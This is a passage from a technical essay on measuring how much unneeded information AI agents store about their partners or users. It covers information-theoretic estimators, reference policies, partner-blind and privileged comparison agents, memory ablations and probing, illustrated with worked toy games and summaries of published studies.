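Part of the trouble is that the second formula itself can give an infinite surplus when a network computes its memory deterministically from continuous observations, such as a partner's exact position. As Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019) explain in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, the mutual information between a continuous input and a continuous, non-constant function of it is infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, and the function can preserve them in tiny variations of its output. The surplus isn't always infinite, however. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that networks with ReLU units, which output zero for all negative inputs, can carry finite information for some continuous inputs.

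With a finite list of traits, the first formula can't exceed $H(Z \mid C(Z))$, but it can still be useless for comparing agents. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that when inputs are discrete and units have strictly increasing activation functions, almost any choice of weights sends different inputs to different internal states. If the same holds for a recurrent network, its hidden state determines the entire history. Every such agent, including an untrained network with random weights, then has the same surplus, which is everything the history revealed about the traits beyond the class.

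Rounding the memory into bins to avoid this problem makes the answer depend on the bins. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) shows that binned mutual information between two continuous variables can be anywhere from 0 to $\log N$ for $N$ observations, whatever the true value. For the colour of a partner, the range is 0 to 1 bit. With very wide bins all memories look the same, and with very narrow ones every memory is unique and seems to identify its partner perfectly. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes how, when a network's states form clusters, bins wider than the gaps between them push the estimate close to zero. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned estimates in earlier studies actually measured how tightly the states clustered.

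Adding noise to the memory makes the surplus better defined, because differences much smaller than the noise no longer count. Goldfeld and colleagues train the network with the noise built in. Their digit classifier made 50 errors on average without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 with noise of 0.5. So noise can remove the finest distinctions without hurting performance. The surplus still depends on the noise level, and *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) cautions that for continuous inputs, noisy estimates also reflect the geometry of the states. A researcher should therefore choose the noise level in advance and also report the surplus at several others.

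When the researcher controls the design, a cleaner option is a network whose units can take only a few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes mutual information exactly in such low-precision networks. Storing a distinction in one of these networks uses some of its limited number of states, so it makes sense to ask whether the agent stored it.

### What a bit can and cannot tell us

Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine a value (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*). It depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't reflect what the information is about. Suppose an assistant remembers two facts about a user that its task doesn't require: the user's favourite colour, which is one of 16 equally common ones, and whether the user has an illness that affects one person in a thousand. The colour adds 4 bits of surplus. The illness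 status adds 0.011 bits, about 350 times less, though most people would object far more to the assistant remembering it.

Part of the problem is that the surplus is an average over users. Nearly all users are healthy, and a reader learns almost nothing new from a record of that. Williams and Beer use a measure called *specific information*, which gives the information about one particular outcome. For the users who are ill, it is almost 10 bits. Reporting the highest value for any kind of user next to the average would at least draw attention to such cases, but it wouldn't distinguish the illness from an equally rare taste in music.

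Mutual information also doesn't measure how easily somebody could read the memory. It stays the same under any reversible re-encoding, so notes scrambled with a fixed key carry as many bits about a user as the same notes in plain English.

Whether information is necessary or surplus does not determine whether it is harmful. A nut allergy is private, but an assistant that orders meals needs to know about it, while the order in which three glimpses occurred is surplus and harms nobody. Somebody has to judge separately how sensitive each trait is, which requires a surplus figure for each trait. These figures should not be added up, because they can count the same information twice. If every red partner wears a hat and no blue partner does, a memory of the colour carries 1 bit about the colour and 1 bit about the hat, but the total surplus is 1 bit.

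## Information needed to learn about a partner and information needed to act

An agent may need a fact about its partner later even if that fact does not affect its best current action. Comparing the agent's memory only with that action counts every such fact as surplus. The history-based surplus formula avoids this mistake because it takes all later actions into account when it groups histories. But that grouping is hard to compute, and the reference policy's current action is much easier to observe, so it is tempting to use the current action alone. In the following game, this shortcut nearly doubles the measured surplus.

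### Three moves by one partner

Suppose a partner goes left with probability 0.7 or with probability 0.3, and the two types are equally common. The agent watches three moves and then names the side the partner usually takes, earning 1 if it is right. Each of the two sequences with all three moves on one side has probability $(0.7^3 + 0.3^3)/2 = 0.185$. Each of the six mixed sequences has probability $(0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.3^2 \times 0.7)/2 = 0.105$. The entropy of the sequence is therefore

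$$2 \times 0.185 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.185} + 6 \times 0.105 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.105} \approx 2.95 \text{ bits}$$

The chain rule splits this into three parts. Left and right are equally likely to lead, so the leading side accounts for 1 bit. The lead is three moves with probability 0.37 and one move with probability 0.63, which adds $h(0.37) = 0.951$ bits. When the lead is one move, the single move to the other side is equally likely to be first, second or third, which adds $0.63 \times \log_2 3 = 0.999$ bits.

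| Part of the record | Bits about the history | Bits about the partner's type | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side leads | 1 | 0.247 | the present answer |
| Size of the lead | 0.951 | 0.058 | revising the answer later |
| Order of the moves | 0.999 | 0 | neither |

After the partner moves left three times, the agent should believe with probability 0.93 that the partner usually goes left. After two lefts and a right, that probability should be 0.70, but the correct answer is "left" in both cases.

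If the agent must answer again after seeing only one more move, the size of the lead still doesn't matter. A lead of three shrinks to two at worst, and a lead of one shrinks at worst to a tie, where the old answer is as good as the other one. If the agent sees two more moves before answering, the size does matter, as in the earlier example with glimpses, because two moves can overturn a lead of one but not a lead of three.

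Remembering the size of the lead helps only modestly. An agent that knows it gives the right answer 78.4% of the time after three moves and 83.7% after five. An agent that remembers only which side led after three moves, but sees the next two in full, does best by switching its answer whenever both of those moves go against it. It is then right 81.9% of the time. A reference policy that may lose 0.02 on the second answer could therefore do without the size of the lead, so the researcher's choice of tolerance affects the result here too.

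Most of these bits describe the history and give little information about the partner. The whole sequence carries only 0.305 bits about the partner's type, and the order again contributes none of them. *The R-algebra of Quasiknowledge and Convex Optimization* (2022) uses coin tosses to show why. An agent that has stored only the count can generate a random sequence with that count, which is as informative about the coin as the true sequence. This assumes that the partner's habit stays fixed. If it drifted, recent moves would be better evidence than old ones, and the order would matter.

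### Summaries that can update themselves

A *self-updating statistic* is a summary of the history that does two things. It always determines the reference policy's current action, and the agent can compute its next value from its present value, the latest action and the new observation. In symbols, the update is

$$Z_{t+1} = \phi(Z_t, Y_{t+1}, A_t)$$

where $Z_t$ is the summary, $Y_{t+1}$ the new observation and $A_t$ the action before it.

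The lead is a self-updating statistic in this game because each move raises or lowers it by one. The agent doesn't need to remember how many moves it has seen. For example, one left move and three lefts in five moves both give a lead of one and a belief of 0.70.

An agent that remembers only which side leads can give the next answer, but it can't keep that memory up to date. If it remembers that left leads and then sees a move to the right, it can't tell whether left still leads. An agent that remembers only the last three moves can easily update its memory by adding the newest move and dropping the oldest, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes, but it may not know which side leads, because that can depend on the dropped moves.

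How much information an agent needs to learn about a partner also depends on which partners it might meet. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an ideal predictor for a coin whose bias could be anything. The predictor needs both the number of heads and the number of tails, because the difference between them is not enough. Heads lead by one after a single head and also after two heads and a tail, but the probability that the next flip is heads is 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second.

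Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, use a stricter definition. They call a summary an *information state* if two conditions hold:

- The summary and the agent's action determine the expected reward.
- They also determine the probabilities of the summary's next value, so the rest of the history would not improve that prediction.

An agent that acts on an information state can earn as much reward as one that acts on the full history. An information state must also predict its own next value, but that condition would be useless alone. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that a summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly.

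An information state can contain more than the agent needs to act well. Suppose one partner always goes left and another always goes right, but the agent will see the partner's side before it has to choose. The agent doesn't need to remember the side beforehand. An information state must still distinguish the partners, because it has to predict the agent's later summary, which will include the side. Ni and colleagues prove that a summary that can predict observations can also predict itself and the reward, and that a summary that can predict itself and the reward is enough to determine the value of every action. Neither step always holds in reverse. A summary that predicts observations may have to include a partner's colour merely because the agent will see the colour again.

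Surplus should therefore be measured against the smallest self-updating statistic for the reference policy, which is the summary $S(H)$ used in the history-based formula. This summary groups histories that lead to the same actions in every continuation. Two histories in the same group stay together after the same new observation, so the summary can be updated from its current value and that observation alone.

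### Trained networks keep information for later

Even networks trained only to predict the next symbol keep more information than that prediction requires. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained one on sequences in which every third bit shows whether the two random bits before it differ. An ideal observer of these sequences moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs themselves ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched distances between next-bit predictions far less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore distinguished histories even when they led to the same next-bit prediction.

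Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, investigated where such information comes from. One of their tasks resembles the three-move game. A network reads a series of random symbols and must then produce whichever symbol was most common. While the random part lasts, the running majority doesn't help predict the next symbol, but the networks represented it anyway. They did so for two reasons:

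- Errors at later positions also train what the network computes at earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls the result *pre-caching*.
- The network uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute something everywhere because it is useful somewhere. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*.

When the researchers blocked both routes, the running majority became much harder to recover from the network during the random part.

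If an agent holds information it has no present use for, pre-caching is a reason to count that information as needed, because the network learned to store it for later. But the information may instead be there because of circuit sharing, in which case it may have no later use in this interaction. We therefore can't infer that an agent will need a fact just because it holds it, and have to use the reference policy to determine whether it will.

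### Paying to find out

An agent that can choose what to observe may need to know the size of the lead immediately. Suppose that after three moves it can either answer or pay 0.05 to watch two more moves first. If all three moves went left, two more can't change the answer, so watching is worth nothing. If left leads by one, there is a 21% chance that both new moves go right. Switching then raises the agent's chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.7, so watching is worth $0.21 \times 0.4 = 0.084$, which is more than the price. The agent should pay only when the lead is one. An agent that had forgotten the size of the lead would gain only 0.035 on average from watching, so it should never pay.

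The current action therefore isn't always too narrow a standard. The size of the lead looks like surplus at this point if the researcher counts only the answers as actions, but it is necessary if the decision to watch also counts. In many real tasks, watching and acting are harder to separate. For example, a cook who walks past a partner to fetch a plate may learn something on the way.

An agent may also have to learn which facts about its partners matter. Suppose it works with a series of partners in one kitchen and must pick the left or right counter for each. The correct counter is either the one on the partner's side or the one given by the partner's colour, with red meaning left and blue meaning right, and the agent doesn't know which rule applies. A red partner who stays on the left doesn't help it find out, because both rules give the same answer. The rules give different answers for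 a blue partner who stays on the left, so the agent learns which one applies when it sees whether its choice was correct.

Until then, the agent needs 2 bits about each partner, one to choose a counter and one to know whether the outcome will distinguish the rules. If half of all partners distinguish them, the agent learns the rule after two partners on average. If the rule turns out to depend on side, colour is surplus from then on. A measure based on a reference policy that knew the rule from the start would have counted colour as surplus all along, and so counted necessary exploration as excessive curiosity.

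### Deciding what to learn

Exploration has no obvious stopping point, since there is nearly always more to learn about a partner. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, give the agent a way to choose how much to learn. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The agent usually tries to find the best arm. Theirs aims for a *target action* $\tilde{A}$ that minimises

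$$I(\mathcal{E}; \tilde{A}) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\bar{r}(A_\star) - \bar{r}(\tilde{A})\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the unknown environment, $A_\star$ the best arm and $\bar{r}$ an arm's average payoff. The first term is the number of bits about the environment that the target requires. The second is the squared loss from settling for the target, and $\beta$ sets how much that loss matters. This is the rate-distortion trade-off used to define the least informed policy, but the agent recalculates it after every observation, given what it has learned so far.

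For example, an assistant might choose among 250 restaurants for a user. If every restaurant is equally likely to be the user's favourite, finding it takes about 8 bits. If any of the user's top 25 will do, and every set of 25 is equally likely, 3.3 bits are enough.

Their algorithm, BLASTS, works as follows in each round:

1. The agent draws a sample of possible environments (64 in the experiments) from its current beliefs.
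2. It calculates target probabilities for every arm in each of these environments. The calculation favours arms that lose little there and that also do well across the other environments, because choosing those takes less information.
3. It picks one of the sampled environments at random, chooses an arm using that environment's target probabilities, and updates its beliefs from the payoff.

The standard comparison is Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the agent's beliefs and picks the arm that would be best in it. Arumugam and Van Roy compared the methods on bandits with either success-or-failure or noisy continuous payoffs, including a problem with 250 arms. BLASTS chose almost at random when $\beta$ was very small and behaved like Thompson sampling when it was very large. At some values in between, it settled on a good-enough arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. At others,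 it found the best arm more efficiently, so aiming to learn less can help even an agent that ends up acting optimally.

They also prove that the total expected loss over $T$ rounds is at most about

$$2\sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, I(\mathcal{E};\tilde{A})} + 2T\epsilon$$

where $\Gamma$ limits the squared loss the agent incurs per bit learned, and $\epsilon$ is the typical loss from settling for the target. A less demanding target reduces the cost of learning but increases the cost of settling.

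This gives a principled limit on what an agent should try to learn about a partner, but not on what it stores. In the experiments, the agent kept an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for every arm, however few bits its target required. The analysis also doesn't cover tasks in which an action affects later rounds, which include most work with a partner.

*The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), also by Arumugam and Van Roy, notes that BLASTS doesn't gather information as efficiently as it could. Their revised method picks actions that keep the loss small relative to the information gained about the target. *Provably Efficient Information-Directed Sampling Algorithms for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, extends this line of work to games between two opponents. Their agents learn a compressed environment, which merges possibilities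 that would lead to nearly the same payoffs.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a main game determines almost the whole payoff and a side game has a negligible effect. For a game with 100 states and four actions per player, ignoring the side game would improve the guarantee on total loss by a factor of about 20. But the agents' uncertainty is about how the game responds to both players' moves, so compressing a partner's traits in the same way would be a further step.

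### Information used only in training

During an interaction, an agent learns by changing its memory. Training changes the network's weights, usually over interactions with many partners, and can use information that the deployed agent never receives. A common method trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, together with a *critic*, which predicts future reward. Training uses these predictions to identify which of the actor's choices turned out better than expected. Only the actor is needed after training, so designers sometimes give the critic the partner's private observations or hidden traits.

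Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that giving the critic private information leaves the actor's average training signal unchanged if the critic also sees the history and its values are exact. In the three-move game, suppose left leads by one and the critic knows the partner's type. It values the answer "left" at 1 for partners who usually go left and at 0 for the others. Partners who usually go left make up 70% of those the actor could be facing, so the average value is 0.7, the same value a critic would assign without the private information. The extra information can make training less noisy, but it doesn't change which policies the training favours.

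The guarantee doesn't cover every method in use, and the critics used in practice are approximations. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that the original version of this technique, whose critic saw the true state but not the history, gives biased estimates.

Even with an unbiased signal, the critic can affect what the agent represents if it shares layers with the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic needs features that predict reward, while the actor needs features that help it choose actions, so a shared network may serve one better than the other. For instance, a partner's speed may determine how many soups a pair will deliver without affecting what the agent should do next. Training the critic then tends to make the shared layers represent speed, and they will still do so after the designer removes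 the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actors and critics with separate networks specialise in different information. Retraining the agent with separate networks is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the critic caused surplus knowledge about the partner.

Such a trace is a habit of inferring speed from what the agent observes. The deployed agent's memory can't contain private data about a new partner that only a critic could have seen. If the agent meets the same partners in training and in use, however, it might recognise a partner and use information about that partner stored in its weights, so the researcher should also test the agent with partners it has never met.

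### Measuring at several moments

We suggest measuring surplus at several points in an interaction, each time against both the current action and all remaining choices. Let $M_t$ be the memory and $H_t$ the history at time $t$, $A^*_t$ the current action of a reference policy that doesn't randomise, and $S_t$ its smallest self-updating statistic. Since $S_t$ determines $A^*_t$, the chain rule gives

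$$I(M_t; H_t \mid A^*_t) = \underbrace{I(M_t; S_t \mid A^*_t)}_{\text{kept for later choices}} + \underbrace{I(M_t; H_t \mid S_t)}_{\text{surplus for all remaining choices}}$$

For an agent that stores all three moves and must answer again after two more, the shortcut gives a surplus of 1.95 bits. Only 0.999 bits of this, the order of the moves, is useless for both answers. The other 0.951 bits are useful for at least one of them.

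The next table shows an agent that stores only the lead. The agent answers after the third and fifth moves, and then the game ends.

| Moment | Bits needed now | Bits needed for all remaining choices | Surplus against current action | Surplus against all remaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After move 3, first answer | 1 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| After move 4, no answer due | 0 | 1.57 | 2.25 | 0.68 |
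| After move 5, last answer | 1 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| After the last answer | 0 | 0 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

The agent follows the same rule throughout, but the information it needs changes, so the surplus a researcher finds depends on when they measure it. After the third move, the agent holds no surplus information. After the fourth, leads of two and four both guarantee the final answer, so the difference between them is surplus. By the end, everything the agent still holds is surplus.

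The most informative times to measure what an agent knows about its partner are just before a choice that depends on the partner, between such choices, and after the last one. If the agent discards a fact after last using it, it probably kept that fact for a purpose. A fact that remains after the last choice is surplus by both standards, unless the agent may meet the partner again. Whether the fact is surplus then depends on which future tasks the reference policy covers. This matters most for assistants that keep notes for future questions they can't predict.

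In a large task, nobody can compute $S_t$ exactly, but a researcher can approximate it by testing the reference policy. The researcher takes two histories, follows both with the same later observations, and checks whether the policy ever acts differently. In the game above, four continuations are enough to distinguish a lead of one from a lead of three, because one of them consists of two moves against the leading side. In a kitchen or a long conversation, the researcher can only sample continuations and may miss a rare one that matters. Some necessary information will then look like surplus, so the researcher should repeat the test with more continuations and check whether the estimated surplus keeps falling.

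## Partner-blind and privileged comparison agents

Nobody can compute a reference policy for a kitchen with two cooks, so researchers train agents to stand in for it. A single trained agent isn't enough, because researchers can't tell from its score how much its knowledge of its partner helped. They therefore train the same kind of agent several times and vary what it can find out about its partner.

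A *partner-blind agent* has no access to its partner's traits. A *privileged agent* receives those traits directly, or receives the partner's private observations. If $V_{\text{blind}}$ and $V_{\text{priv}}$ are their average rewards with the same population of partners, the *value gap* is

$$G = V_{\text{priv}} - V_{\text{blind}}$$

An ordinary agent has to learn about its partner by watching, and usually scores somewhere in between. The share of the gap it recovers is

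$$\frac{V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{blind}}}{V_{\text{priv}} - V_{\text{blind}}}$$

Suppose the blind agent delivers 10 soups per episode, the privileged agent 16 and the ordinary agent 14.5. The privileged agent delivers 6 more soups than the blind agent, and the ordinary agent delivers 4.5 more, or 75% of that gap.

Toolkits for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates often leave out the blind agent. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) and *JaxAHT* (2026) compare an agent with a trained approximation of the best response to each teammate, and *JaxAHT* divides the agent's reward by the approximation's. If the privileged agent plays the best response to each partner, the ordinary agent above scores 91% by this measure. But the blind agent scores 63%, so an agent can achieve most of that 91% without knowing anything about the partner.

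It is hard to make an agent blind to its partner without removing other abilities. The Overcooked study of emergent partner models uses a network without memory as one of its baselines, but such a network also forgets which pot it has filled, so the gap between it and an agent with memory includes the value of all memory, not just memory of the partner. An agent that can't see its partner will bump into them. We suggest keeping the network, its memory and its view of the kitchen, and replacing the partner at short, random intervals during training. The agent can still avoid a cook who is in its way, but gains little from remembering that cook's habits.

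### Reward is not bits

The value gap measures how much reward partner information adds, not how many bits of it the task requires. Suppose an agent earns 1 for picking the correct counter out of two equally likely ones, and the correct counter depends on the partner. The privileged agent earns 1 and the blind agent averages 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the task requires 1 bit. With 16 equally likely counters and a reward of 0.533, the privileged agent earns 0.533 and the blind agent averages 0.033. The gap is still 0.5, but the task requires 4 bits.

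Nor does the share recovered reveal a surplus, since storing a useless fact usually costs no reward.

The privileged agent also has an advantage because, like a clairvoyant reference, it never has to find anything out. In ten rounds of the side-and-colour game, the privileged agent earns 10 and the blind agent earns 5 on average. An agent that sees its partner clearly after the first round earns 9.5 at best, so even with perfect play it recovers only 90% of the gap between the blind and privileged agents.

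A measured gap of zero can mean that partner information doesn't help, or that the privileged agent never learned to use it. A negative gap larger than sampling error means that training didn't find the best privileged policy, as long as the partners' policies don't change in response to the agent having the information. The agent can always ignore the extra information, so the best privileged policy does at least as well as the best blind one.

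Poor training can also make the gap too small without making it zero. *JaxAHT* reports that training an agent from scratch against one teammate often underestimates the best possible reward. It therefore tests every trained response with every teammate and, for most teammates, uses the highest reward any response achieves with that teammate. If a better privileged agent delivered 18 soups instead of 16, the ordinary agent's share of the gap would fall from 75% to 56%.

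In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), each language-model agent first attempts every task alone with all the facts, and its teamwork score counts only the tasks it passed alone. A researcher measuring a value gap could likewise exclude tasks that the agent fails even when it has all the partner information.

Memory can also change an agent's score for reasons unrelated to information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls an environment "memory-improvable" if agents with more information about its state outperform agents with less, other factors being equal. But adding memory changes other factors too, such as the number of parameters and how hard the network is to train. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, measure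 these side effects with pairs of games that are identical except that one version hides part of the state. They define

$$\text{Memory Bias} = J(\text{memory, all visible}) - J(\text{no memory, all visible})$$

$$\text{Observability Gap} = J(\text{memory, all visible}) - J(\text{memory, part hidden})$$

where $J$ is the average reward. When everything is visible, memory has nothing to add, so any difference it makes is a side effect. Wang and colleagues found that this bias varied between seven types of memory. In two of the games, larger memories tended to narrow the Observability Gap but worsen the bias.

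In ForkWorld, a recurrent agent performed much worse than a memoryless one even when both knew whether the controls were swapped. The privileged agent should therefore have the same kind of memory as the agent it is compared with.

### From LIAM to later designs

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) is an early study with both partner-blind and privileged comparison agents. Its agent, LIAM, uses a recurrent encoder to summarise its own observations and actions. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from that summary, so the encoder learns to capture what the agent's own experience reveals about the partner. After training, the agent keeps only the encoder.

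The researchers tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other players. In the first game, two agents guide each other to coloured landmarks, in the second, two agents forage for food, and in the third, LIAM plays a prey that flees from three predators. The lower comparison agent had no explicit partner model, and the upper one received the other players' observations and actions during play. In all three games, LIAM's average reward over five training runs was closer to the upper agent's than to the lower one's.

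This suggests that LIAM could infer much of what was worth knowing from its own experience, but the comparison agents differ from the ideal ones in two ways. The lower agent was recurrent, so it could learn about its partner without an explicit model. This makes the gap too small. The upper agent received more than the partner's traits. In the landmark game, only the partner can see which colour the agent should go to, and in the foraging game, the partner sees the whole grid while the agent sees four cells in each direction. The gap therefore also includes the value of facts about the agent's own goal and surroundings.

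*JaxAHT* later compared LIAM and a similar method, MeLIBA, with standard reinforcement learning, using teammates that the agents had not met in training. Modelling the teammate helped mainly in scenarios where teammates kept to particular roles. In other scenarios, the differences between teammates may rarely have changed what the agent should do, so knowing them would have helped little.

In small tasks, researchers can plan the privileged policies instead of training them. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) used two such references. Both knew which task or type of teammate they faced, but only one saw the full state, so the difference between them measures the value of seeing it. In a pursuit game with 552 states and three types of teammate, an agent that had to infer the type did almost as well as the reference with the same limited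 view. The lower comparison was an agent that acted at random. A partner-blind agent could do much better than that, so we can't calculate the share of the value gap from these results.

### What memory is worth in 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared recurrent and memoryless policies in 37 cooperative scenarios. They trained teams with two standard algorithms, one in which each critic uses only its own agent's information and one with a centralised critic. In the original Overcooked, where everything is visible, they used only the first. They trained each set-up ten times, then paired recurrent and memoryless runs with the same scenario, algorithm and random seed to test whether the recurrent ones got significantly higher rewards.

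They also measured how much an agent's history $H_t$ reveals about its action $A_t$ once its current observation $O_t$ is known:

$$I(H_t; A_t \mid O_t)$$

For recurrent policies, the hidden state represents the history. A related measure tests whether adding a teammate's history and observation to the agent's own improves predictions of the agent's action.

| Group of scenarios | Number | Memory improved reward | Teammate's information helped predict actions |
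|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving to landmarks, signalling) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps (team combat) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax (agents share one robot body) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game with hints) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| **All** | **37** | **16** | **26** |

Tessera and colleagues found that memory improved reward in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, but by their test, actions depended on history in all of them. They conclude that much of this dependence could be redundant, meaning that agents track the past without gaining anything over what they currently see. Wang and colleagues similarly found that earlier observations affected networks' estimates of future reward in games where everything was visible and the past should not have mattered.

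The count of 16 depends on how well training worked. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on hints, so memory should help, but the recurrent agents did not score significantly higher than the memoryless ones. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithms failing to exploit memory. In 14 of the 37 scenarios, the median difference favoured the memoryless agents. In one original Overcooked kitchen, that difference was 220 points, or 11 deliveries at 20 points each. A recurrent agent could match a memoryless one by ignoring its memory, so a shortfall of that size points to a training problem.

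Tessera and colleagues based the finding about all 37 scenarios on a *permutation null*, a shuffling check like the one for false positives in surplus estimates. They shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode, which destroys any real link between history and action, and repeated the estimate. They counted the dependence as meaningful if the original estimate exceeded the mean of the shuffled estimates.

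This test is lenient because, even with no dependence, the original estimate would exceed that mean about half the time. Tessera and colleagues also take the highest value across agents and training set-ups. With four independent tries, at least one would exceed its mean by luck 94% of the time. A stricter test would require the original to exceed 95% of the shuffled estimates, and would take the same maximum for the shuffled data.

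Shuffling the actions also breaks their link with the current observation. Even if a cook reacts only to what it currently sees, its history will predict its actions, because consecutive observations in a kitchen are similar. Conditioning on the current observation should remove this effect, but estimators do so imperfectly when observations are detailed. A better null would swap histories only between moments with similar current observations. Memoryless policies offer another check, because the measure's true value for them is exactly zero.

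The measure based on a teammate's information has a similar problem. Each agent chooses its action using only its own history and observation, so once those are fully known, a teammate's information can't improve the prediction of that action. Estimates above the null probably reflect incomplete conditioning on the agent's history and observation.

Even a real dependence on history would not show that an agent had stored knowledge of its partner. The agent may be acting on its memory of a pot it filled or a corridor it just left. The agents also played with the teammates they had trained with, so everything an agent knew about its teammates' habits could be in its weights. The measure also misses any fact about a partner that the agent remembers but never acts on.

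### Giving or withholding a partner's identity

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) directly varied what agents knew about their partners. In some of their experiments, 32 learning agents chose opponents and played the prisoner's dilemma with them over many rounds. Each agent saw its opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half of the set-ups, it also saw a five-bit label identifying the opponent.

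Without labels, the length of the history did not significantly affect how often both players cooperated. With labels and a one-action history, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. With labels and 5 or 10 past actions, it was above 50%, which was not significantly different from the set-ups without labels.

Son and colleagues attribute the drop to how much each kind of agent has to learn. A defecting agent only needs to learn how to exploit the opponent it has picked. Cooperative agents attract many opponents and have to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. With a longer history, agents can respond to behaviour and depend less on the labels.

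All 32 agents got the labels at once and kept adapting to one another, so the drop in cooperation doesn't mean that the labels were useless to the agents who received them, or that training failed. To measure what information is worth to one agent, the researcher should give it to that agent alone and keep the partners' policies fixed.

### Fitting models that ignore the partner

Researchers often can't retrain a large language model to make it partner-blind, but they can check whether a model of a partner-blind agent explains the language model's choices. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, did this with 800 agents based on Llama-3.3-70B. Each agent repeatedly chose one of nine locations, where higher rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, it played 60 rounds with a partner, and the pair went to the midpoint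 of their two choices. The researchers compared three models of behaviour for each agent and for each of 764 people, with a penalty for extra parameters.

| Model of the agent's choices | Best fit, language-model agents | Best fit, people |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the partner | 18.4% | 11.1% |
| Becomes bolder or more cautious when paired | 28.9% | 20.9% |
| Gives weight to the partner's predicted choice | 52.8% | 67.9% |

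Only the last model uses a prediction about the particular partner. An agent that becomes bolder with any partner could fit the middle model without knowing anything about its current partner. So for nearly half of the language-model agents, the best-fitting model needs no information about where the partner will go.

However, those agents still had that information. They learned their partner's choice after every round, and their prompts included a record of earlier rounds. The researchers even asked them to predict the partner's next choice before making their own. So when a partner-ignoring model fits well, it shows that partner information had little visible effect on the agent's choices, but the agent may still have held that information in memory. The researchers also tested only one language model and set its attitudes to risk with short persona prompts.

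### Matching the reward with less memory

To get from reward to surplus information, the researcher can compare the agent with an equally good one that has less memory:

1. Train agents with progressively smaller memories, for example by using fewer units or allowing each unit only a few values.
2. Find the smallest memory that still earns as much as the original agent, within a declared tolerance, with every type of partner.
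3. Estimate how many bits each agent's memory holds about the partner, at the same point in the task and with the same method.

Suppose the original agent matches its partner's side 98% of the time and remembers the colour perfectly. If its errors are random, its memory holds 0.86 bits about the side and 1 bit about the colour. If an agent with a single two-valued memory unit also matches the side 98% of the time, it does so with only 0.86 bits. The original agent's bit about the colour is therefore unnecessary for that level of reward.

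The smaller agent may still remember partner information it doesn't need, because a limit on total memory doesn't force it to discard that information first. It may forget the layout of the kitchen instead. The difference between the two agents may therefore understate the surplus, and a difference of zero doesn't show that the original agent has none. The researcher can get a closer estimate by penalising information about partner traits during training instead of limiting total memory.

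The researcher should train several agents at each memory size, because failing to find a smaller agent that succeeds is weak evidence that the original memory is necessary. If even one run out of ten produces a small agent that succeeds, and it scores as well in fresh episodes, then that much memory is enough to earn the reward.

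## Reading partner traits from an agent's internal state

Comparing rewards shows how much partner information is worth, but an agent can also hold information that never affects its reward. To find it, researchers have to look inside the agent, and they usually do so with probes. This takes five steps:

1. Let the agent work with many partners, and save its internal state at a chosen moment in every episode.
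2. Label each saved state with the trait of that episode's partner, such as "fast" or "slow".
3. Set some of the partners aside, along with all their episodes.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from the saved state, using only the remaining partners. The agent itself doesn't change.
5. Test the probe on the partners set aside.

A linear probe multiplies the internal state by a table of learned weights, adds constants, and turns the result into a probability for each value of the trait. If $q(Z \mid M)$ is the probability it gives to the partner's true trait $Z$ when the memory is $M$, then

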